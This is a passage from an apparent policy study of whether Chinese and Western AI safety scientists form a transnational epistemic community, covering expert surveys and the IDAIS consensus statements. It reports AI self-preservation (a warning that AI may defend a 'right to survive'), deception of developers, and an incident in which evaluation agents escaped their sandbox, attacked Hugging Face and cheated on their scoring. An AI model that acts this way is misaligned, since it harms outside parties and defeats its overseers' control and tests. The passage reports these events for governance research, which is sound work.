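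Chinese scientists have offered other reasons. Zeng said in 2023 that a superintelligence might see people as people now see ants, and asked why it should be kind to people if they were unkind to other forms of life. He thought humans were the main obstacle to coexistence. This is a moral claim about how people should live with other beings, and goes well beyond wanting to keep machines under control. Someone who holds this view can support the same safety test as a longtermist. The two might later disagree about what a safe AI should be like, but no government has yet asked them to settle that.

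### Causal beliefs

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared what experts in the two countries say about the danger. They searched Chinese sources for the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and found further keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They favoured statements by officials and their likely academic advisers. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

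Experts in both countries worried about AI systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, warned in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Bengio described almost the same mechanism to a US Senate committee in 2023, saying that a goal that implies an AI's own survival could lead to loss of control. Fang cannot have taken the idea from that testimony, but Western writers had been making similar arguments for years before his warning.

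The other named scientists are less specific. Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humanity might have done better never to discover uranium, which shows alarm but doesn't explain how AI would cause harm. Yao is included only as a signatory of a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which is weaker evidence of what he thinks causes the danger than a paper of his own would be. Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%, but warns that such figures often come without a time frame and that people mean different things by "doom".

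Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so their comparison can't show how common the concern is in either country. They call their method subjective and describe the Chinese scholars with existential concerns as an influential minority. The American side also includes few scientists. Apart from politicians, they quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Bengio, who works in Montreal and signs the joint statements himself. The comparison is therefore better evidence that some Chinese experts use the same causal account as Bengio than that AI scientists in the two countries reached it independently.

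It also found a difference in what Chinese institutions mean by safety. In one document, a Chinese standards committee on information security told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves, and listed content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main security risks. A Western scientist could endorse the first warning and reject the second, even though both count as AI security in China.

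### A divided profession

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the security incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They thought forecasts of such danger overestimated existing technology and took too little account of the real world's complexity.

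Those who want governments to act sometimes claim more agreement than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Its evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is a large share but still a minority. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement on extinction risk in 2023. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the public response to that statement glossed over several deep divisions among experts.

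Surveys give very different impressions of how large the worried group is. The research group AI Impacts has asked researchers since 2016 to estimate the probability of disaster. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its latest results, published in September 2026. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose three concerns from a list. The publication Cybernews ran the newest and smallest survey, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes.

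| Survey | Date of answers | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,489 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Mean 18%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
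| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | 272 experts | Top three of 24 risks for 2025–2030 | 26.8% weapons and cyberattacks; 21.6% dangerous capabilities |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 | Is it plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible; 33% somewhat; 8% not at all |

The first two results can both be true, even though they look contradictory. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is happening already. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. But their own question can miss concern about existential risk, because it captures only each respondent's first worry. They also counted "existential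 risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" as separate answers. These total about 8% at most, which is more than their headline figure of 3% but still small.

About nine in ten of the people contacted for the surveys by AI Impacts and by O'Donovan and colleagues did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. Neither survey provides much evidence about views in China. Only 8% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents who named a country worked in China, and that questionnaire was only in English. Portfolio's account of the AI Impacts survey gives no breakdown by country.

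Some of the researchers' disagreement about AI's dangers probably comes from disagreement about whether very capable AI is coming at all. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable. About 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. In October 2026, 22% of Cybernews's respondents thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

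Familiarity with the arguments may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People may become worried when they study the subject, or they may study it because they were already worried. A survey taken at a single moment can't show which came first, so researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they learned about safety research. O'Donovan and colleagues draw a nearly opposite lesson from the sociology of technology, that those closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

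### Tests of validity

Bengio acknowledged in February 2026 that in AI, perhaps unlike in climate, "the scientists themselves don't always agree on what to expect" or on how to interpret the existing science (Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026). He compared loss of control over AI to a climate tipping point, which past data can't confirm in advance, and argued that policymakers should still pay attention when the possible harm is catastrophic.

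Molina and Rowland had predicted a change in a quantity that instruments could measure again and again while most of the ozone layer was still there. A permanent loss of human control would happen at most once, and time without one tells scientists surprisingly little. Suppose, with invented figures, that one scientist puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 1% and another at 20%. If all ten years pass safely, the first scientist looks better, but not by much. An observer who began by giving the two views equal odds would end at only 55% for the first:

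$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.55$$

If the risk is the same every year, one safe year would move the observer from 50% to about 50.5%. A catastrophe would settle the question much faster, but too late for anyone to use the answer.

The forecasts also shift with the wording of the question. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Forecasts that varied this much with the wording would not have persuaded ozone negotiators.

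Scientists have therefore tried to break loss of control into parts they can observe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's ability to undermine human control from its propensity to use that ability against its developers' wishes. Laboratories can test for both. The Chinese standards committee's warning about deception and self-replication concerns similar behaviour, so experts in the two countries partly agree on what to look for. They are also working on a common vocabulary. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) mentions a bilateral AI glossary that came out of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua. The experts have not agreed on how much a given test result should raise estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, and the Singapore document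 notes a lack of expert consensus on how likely loss of control is.

By early 2026 there was more evidence to consider. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year, when frontier models, the most capable of their time, began to show early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. Such awareness makes tests harder to trust, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised that researchers were watching. A bad result is more informative, though a critic can still ask whether the experimenters created a situation that would never arise in normal use.

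An incident in July 2026 partly answered that objection because it harmed a company outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them and to cheat on it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relays Bloomberg's view that those who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and that the summer's incidents may have brought their fears to public attention.

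The incident ought to narrow the disagreement about whether AI agents can coordinate and cause harm that their developers did not intend. It does much less to settle whether people could lose control permanently. OpenAI was able to contain the agents afterwards, and LeCun can point to the badly sealed test environment. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Both men can hold their views while accepting the same facts about the attack.

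Nobody has yet measured whether the incidents changed opinion across the profession, and all the larger surveys predate them. In the AI Impacts series, the median estimate of a catastrophic outcome had already doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so a further rise in the next round would not by itself show that the incidents caused it. The Cybernews survey came after the incidents, but it had only 103 respondents and used a different question.

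The worried scientists have passed an easier version of Haas's test of whether experts retreat when the evidence goes against them. In 2025 the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, reported a broad consensus that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. A campaigner would have had little reason to volunteer that. The test was easier because the finding concerned existing systems and left the scientists' argument about future ones intact.

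### A common policy aim

In signed statements, the Chinese and Western scientists agree most clearly about policy. Members of both groups have called for red lines, safety tests before deployment and international coordination. These proposals resemble the common set of practices Haas described. Agreement on testing is probably the firmest, because scientists can support it however likely they think disaster is.

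They agree less about whether anyone should slow down. When Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought it too little and said that companies could stop on their own. The wider profession is split almost evenly. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, though 72% wanted more AI safety research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The question is even more awkward in China, where the government treats safety as secondary to economic growth, so a scientist who asks for a halt is asking the government to put safety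 first.

### Kalish's case for a community without influence

Kalish (2025) applies the theory of epistemic communities to the whole AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. The thesis, *Existential Risk*, concludes that the movement had acquired many of the attributes of an epistemic community but had no lasting influence on policy in either country. Kalish gives a realist explanation, that competition between great powers limited what the experts could achieve.

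The Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate weakened that support, and the US government went back to treating AI as something to deploy for strategic advantage. The Chinese state backed principles of AI ethics and gave some of the experts a role in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish infers that a state can sideline even a robust community of experts when their agenda conflicts with what the state wants from a technology.

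Kalish's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on whom he counts as members and on the standard of influence. The thesis treats researchers, scientists and advocates as one coalition, whereas Haas would have separated the experts from the campaigners. The scientists may have changed how officials understood the problem even if the campaigners failed to win regulation. "Lasting policy influence" is also a demanding standard, higher than gaining access or having wording adopted. Both of Kalish's two cases ended in failure, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was great-power competition or something else, such as divisions within the profession, which allow a government that prefers speed to find a distinguished scientist who agrees with it. The period he studies also ends before the experiments and incidents that Bengio and others now cite.

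### Company scientists and state scholars

Haas's definition does not exclude people with employers, but in AI the employers have unusually large stakes. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing recklessly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment and stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A sceptic might say that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind herself said, in a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, that people should be wary of her because a laboratory pays her.

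Commercial interest could push a scientist towards alarm or away from it, though. Warnings of catastrophe may make a product seem more powerful, but they also invite regulation and can frighten customers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, so company researchers seem, on average, to be less concerned. The laboratory interviews can't show otherwise, because their organisers found participants through their own contacts and admit that safety staff are over-represented.

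A reasonable approach is to judge each scientist separately from their employer. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincere belief than a company's press release, because he gave up his job. Hubinger can belong to the community while Anthropic is one of the organisations the community tries to persuade, as CFC manufacturers were in Haas's account of ozone. Amodei is harder to place because he has warned of catastrophe since at least 2023, when he testified to the Senate, but also runs a company whose competitors would have to follow any rule he proposes. It seems safer to treat him as the head of an interest group who may share the community's causal beliefs.

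A rule that excluded state employees would remove most of the Chinese side, including Yao, Zhang and Zeng, because Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are state institutions. It would also have excluded Velikhov. Cross is willing to count experts inside government, which is more useful here, provided there is some way to check that they act independently.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and Fang's paper of 2020 came three years before the first global AI safety summit. These scientists were therefore not simply repeating a line that the government had adopted in response to foreign concern. Carnegie says that the presence of senior Chinese figures at international forums later helped to legitimise safety as a possible policy priority. The scientists' later statements are harder to interpret, since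 a scientist who speaks at an international meeting may hold the view sincerely and also be serving an official wish for China to have a voice there.

It is even harder to infer Chinese scientists' values from what they leave out. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on AI safety. The pieces' summaries were often urgent and credible, but they tended to avoid discussing rivalry with the United States and control by the Communist Party. A Chinese scientist's silence about the state's own use of AI may therefore reflect limits on what people can publish rather than a difference in values.

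### One community, two, or a faction

The AI research profession as a whole is not an epistemic community, because its members disagree about whether the danger is serious and what to do about it. The worried scientists come much closer to being one. They are a faction within their profession, like the Keynesians in economics, but that does not disqualify them, since the American strategists behind the ABM Treaty also had strong rivals in their own field.

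It is less certain that the faction is a single transnational community. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI specialists discussed safety, after leading Western scientists had been issuing warnings for many years. Together with the Chinese concerns of the late 2010s, this suggests that two groups started separately, with the Western one larger and more vocal, and then came into closer contact. The contact has survived bad relations between their governments. China Focus argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy broke down. US Senator Bernie Sanders also hosted Zeng and Xue Lan, another leading Chinese academic, on a panel on existential risk.

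On balance, the evidence supports a small transnational community with a firm Western core and a smaller Chinese membership. Its members agree more clearly on how AI could cause catastrophe and which policies are needed than on deeper values or how to judge the likelihood of disaster. The evidence for the Chinese membership is weaker because it comes from public statements by perhaps a dozen senior people. If private interviews or early papers showed that most of them considered catastrophe a remote possibility and joined the dialogues mainly to keep in contact with foreign colleagues, it would be more accurate to describe a Western community with Chinese contacts.

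## What Chinese and Western scientists have signed together

Chinese and Western scientists have signed most of their joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small, invitation-only meetings run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting in October 2023. The group has met five times, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and published a consensus statement each time.

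Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to Pugwash, and the format is similar. The IDAIS statements are the clearest evidence of what worried scientists in China and the West agree on, because the participants had to settle on specific proposals. They are weaker evidence of how strongly each person holds those views, since a consensus text rarely matches what any one signatory would have written alone.

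### The five statements

At Ditchley Park the scientists mainly wanted to establish that they shared a concern. Their statement, dated 31 October 2023, came just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It called coordinated global action critical to keeping "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity. The scientists wanted AI systems to follow their designers' intentions and society's norms, withstand malicious attacks and remain under sufficient human control. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

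In Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines against building AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK quotes their warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They compared the cooperation they wanted with the efforts that had averted nuclear war.

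The list of forbidden capabilities went well beyond shared concern, because a law or treaty could include it. But the list left difficult questions open. For example, an AI system that writes code for its successor is in some sense improving AI, and a prohibition would have to specify how much human involvement makes that acceptable.

In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists discussed how to make such limits hold. The Safe AI Forum hosted this meeting with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the meeting's focus as enforcing the Beijing red lines. The participants called AI safety a "global public good". Every state benefits from such a good whoever pays for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. They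 made three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions, through which states could coordinate their response to AI risks.
- Safety assurance frameworks, which would require more comprehensive guarantees that AI systems are safe.
- More funding for safety research and for verification, so that states could check the claims of developers and of each other.

They also suggested that states treat AI safety as a separate area of academic and technical cooperation, so that they could work together on it while competing in other areas. The verification proposal resembles the seismic stations of the 1980s, but no comparably simple instrument can show what a rival is training in a data centre.

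The Safe AI Forum held the Shanghai dialogue of 22–25 July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a Chinese institute that Yao heads. The dialogue was about deception by AI systems, and the scientists wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, acknowledged that much of the content echoed earlier statements. Those statements, however, had treated the risks as lying mostly in the future.

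Sixteen months earlier, many of the same people had asked for a ban on developing systems that can deceive their creators. They now reported evidence that developers had built such systems. In response, they asked for mandatory safety evaluations before release, monitoring before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

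The red lines had also changed. The Beijing list covered what a system is able to do, while the Shanghai statement covered actions that a system must never take. Behaviour is easier to observe than capability, so the newer version may be more practical to verify. However, inspectors may learn of a violation only after it has happened, and it might happen outside a test.

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang founded, published the full statement in May 2026. This time the scientists wrote mostly about how people might misuse AI. They warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that frontier systems could already do in hours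 coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They reported that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. By mid-2025 AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

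The London proposals are more detailed than the summaries of earlier ones. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They thought delay mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. For biology, they asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They also proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with early access for public authorities to the riskiest models. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

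Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai, but the London statement nine months later mentions it only at the end, among the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The scientists say they focused on cybersecurity because the potential for harm was most acute there. But cybersecurity was also easier to discuss with Beijing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, judges that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain support in China, while shared measures against cyber, biological and chemical misuse may be more viable.

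Both explanations could be true. If the second contributed, the governments and the scientists were shaping each other's agendas, and a later agreement between Washington and Beijing on misuse would be weaker evidence that the scientists had persuaded anyone. Asia Society was describing a conference held three months after the London meeting, so its judgement doesn't show why the organisers chose the topic. Early drafts or planning notes would be better evidence.

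The London forecast is also unusual because it has a date. If people with few resources still cannot mount state-level cyberattacks by the spring of 2027, the signatories' written forecast will have been wrong, and their response would be a fair version of Haas's test. But the wording could let them claim they were right, since almost any serious attack by a small group might count as using "certain" state-level capabilities.

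### How the scientists present a statement

At a dialogue, the invited experts usually discuss technical and policy questions first, agree on a text, and then take it to people with power. In Beijing, the scientists discussed research and possible regulation on the first day and presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. In Venice, they presented their statement to a group of policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In Shanghai, they again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after the technical sessions.

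In diplomatic terms, the scientists write the text in a Track 2 discussion and then present it at something closer to a Track 1.5 meeting. Officials do not negotiate the wording, which protects the scientists' independence, and they commit themselves to nothing by listening. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* says that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This is the organisers' own description of a private meeting with unnamed guests. It is evidence that the scientists had access to officials but not of much more, since the officials would probably have said something similar out of politeness, whatever their ministry thought.

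Concordia AI reports that around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. Yao accompanied Hinton, and Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety". Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised risks such as loss of control, his main subject in public that week, but the official summaries do not specify which dangers they discussed.

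Some of the signatories also worked for governments or intergovernmental bodies. Karine Perset signed the Ditchley Park statement while working for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich states. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was a senior official at Singapore's digital regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, ran Singapore's AI Safety Institute. None of them necessarily spoke for an employer, but some of the people the statements address were among the signatories.

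Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research labels the English version of the London statement as the original and the Chinese version as an official translation, but the two differ in places. The English version refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese version refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English version also describes some damage from cyberattacks as "now likely", which the Chinese version describes as hard to avoid.

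These look like translation slips and don't change the recommendations, but they do affect process tracing. A researcher who wants to know whether a Chinese policy document borrowed from IDAIS has to compare it with the Chinese text, because a phrase that matches the English may never have appeared in the version Chinese officials read.

### Who signed, and how often

The IDAIS lists for the first four statements contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders as signatories of the London statement and mentions numerous others.

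| Statement | Signatories | Based in China | Had signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 |

Of the 58 signatories, 25 worked in China, 11 in the United States, six in Britain, three in Canada, two in Singapore and four elsewhere in Europe. Another four worked for the Safe AI Forum, and three people outside China are listed without a post. Totals by nationality would differ because several signatories work abroad. Chinese participation depended heavily on where the meeting took place. There were few Chinese signatories at Ditchley Park, but they made up more than half of the list in Beijing and nearly half in Shanghai.

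The Chinese and Western signatories also came from different kinds of institution. Some people hold several posts, so classifying them takes a little judgement. Tang Jie, for example, is chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu and a Tsinghua professor, and counts as a company signatory in this table.

| Main post | Based in China | Based elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| University | 8 | 14 |
| Government, state-linked, intergovernmental or standards body | 9 | 4 |
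| Company | 6 | 1 |
| Non-profit, think tank or independent institute | 1 | 10 |
| Former senior official, or no post given | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 33 |

Chinese universities such as Tsinghua are state institutions too, so the table understates how close the Chinese signatories are to their government. The nine signatories in the second row come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is probably the most important of these for policy. Concordia AI says it plays an important role in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. Two of its staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed in Shanghai, and they are the signatories closest to the people who draft China's technical rules.

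Most large AI companies have no employees among the signatories. The six Chinese company signatories include two from Zhipu and one each from ByteDance and StepFun, but nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek. The only company signatory outside China is Sam Bowman of Anthropic. No employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any of the first four statements, even though the proposals would apply directly to those companies. Company scientists may agree with a statement but be unable to sign it, so their absence is weak evidence of their private views. Still, the statements are not an agreement between the laboratories building the most capable systems.

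Six people signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. Gleave and Heide come from the organisations behind the series. Of the other four, only Yao is in China. Eight people signed three statements, including Hinton, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Fourteen signed two and 30 signed one. All four founders also signed in London, which these counts exclude.

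A few of these totals are uncertain, but not in ways that change the overall pattern. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song as Venice signatories, although neither is on the IDAIS list for that meeting. It also credits one Safe AI Forum staff member with two earlier signatures.

The signatories are better described as a small, stable core with a changing outer group than as a closed group. The share who had signed before rose from 46% in Beijing to 66% in Shanghai, but the pool of former signatories had grown from 19 to 47, so more people could return. The proportion of that pool who returned fell from 58% to 45%. Each meeting also brought in at least 11 new people, and eight of the 11 in Shanghai worked in China.

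That core is nonetheless narrow on the Chinese side. Only 11 of the 25 signed more than once, and nearly half of the 25 held posts at Tsinghua, BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many IDAIS signatories also appear on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Several international documents that express the same concern may therefore reflect the views of the same few dozen people.

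Cross associates cohesion with influence, but the participants' agreement is very weak evidence of how many other scientists would agree. The organisers choose whom to invite, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to spend three days drafting a warning about it.

Not everyone who attended a meeting signed its statement. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted. Two of his researchers signed the statement, but he is not listed as a signatory. His reasons are not public. He may have objected to part of the text, or, as head of a state-backed laboratory, he may have needed permission that a junior researcher did not.

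Hinton signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, but he seems not to have been there in person. IDAIS lists him among the scientists who worked on the statement during the event, yet Concordia AI writes that his visit to China in July 2025 appears to have been his first. He may have joined by video or signed afterwards. A signature is evidence that someone endorsed the text, but only people who were present could have heard an official's questions over dinner, so attendance matters when tracing how ideas spread.

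### Letters and papers outside the dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists had signed the same statement before the first dialogue. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the signatories included high-level figures from China's AI community. The statement committed them to little. So many people could agree to it partly because it leaves out how AI might cause extinction and what governments should do about it.

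"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, committed its authors to far more. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* lists Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue among them. At least eight of the authors have also signed IDAIS statements, so the paper comes mostly from the same community.

According to the University of Oxford (2024), the paper called for companies to submit "safety cases" showing that their systems cannot cause harm, as the aviation industry does, which would shift the burden of proof to developers. It also called for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable future systems, it said governments should be ready to license development, restrict AI's autonomy in important social roles, and halt development and deployment.

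The paper's ideas were not new. When TIME covered an earlier version in October 2023, it found that the recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The paper is more useful as evidence of who was willing to endorse them. Three senior academics at a Chinese state university endorsed the view that governments must be prepared to stop the development of some AI systems. That is a clearer commitment than agreeing that extinction would be bad, and it is harder to dismiss as diplomatic courtesy because authors are responsible for the argument of a scientific paper. They did not, however, ask any government to stop development now.

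In September 2025 a much broader group called for an international agreement on AI red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists its supporters as including 200 experts, more than 70 organisations, and former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Ireland, Taiwan, Argentina and Greece. The call covered both dangerous uses of AI and dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and listed harms ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. One possible route it outlined was for some states to draft red lines, scientists to publish standards for verifying them, international forums to endorse them by 2026, and governments to eventually negotiate a binding treaty.

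By early October 2026, with less than three months left before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. A global one also looked unlikely soon, because the main powers were not joining the same institutions. Asia Society reports that WAICO, a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, began in July with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. It also reports that Chinese regulators were still focused on information security and political content. The deadline may have helped attract publicity, but there is no sign that it changed any government's timetable.

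The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 came out of an assembly that linked AI with nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes participants from AI companies, peace organisations, nuclear research and several religions, alongside the laureates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) warns that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement in a crisis, or even replaces it, and that job losses, cyberattacks and false information could make conflict between nuclear states more likely. These concerns overlap with those of the IDAIS scientists but depend less on AI escaping human control, so a government could accept most of them while believing that its own AI systems will always follow instructions.

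It is unclear whether any scientist based in China signed the Rome Declaration, the 2025 red lines call or an October 2026 letter from about 400 scientists. The confirmed cases are the 2023 statement, the *Science* paper and the IDAIS texts. A signature on the Rome Declaration from a scientist in China would be especially informative, because signing a call to slow a race between states would mean publicly asking China to show restraint too. By contrast, the London statement, the most recent text that Yao and Zhang are known to have signed, deals mainly with criminals and terrorists.

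## Organisations that link Chinese and Western experts

Scientists in China and the West rarely arrange their own meetings. They depend on organisations that bring together experts and officials from different countries, introduce them and translate for them. The best documented are Concordia AI in Beijing, the Safe AI Forum in the United States, and a partnership between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). If concern about catastrophe has spread between China and the West through identifiable contacts, these organisations probably arranged many of those contacts.

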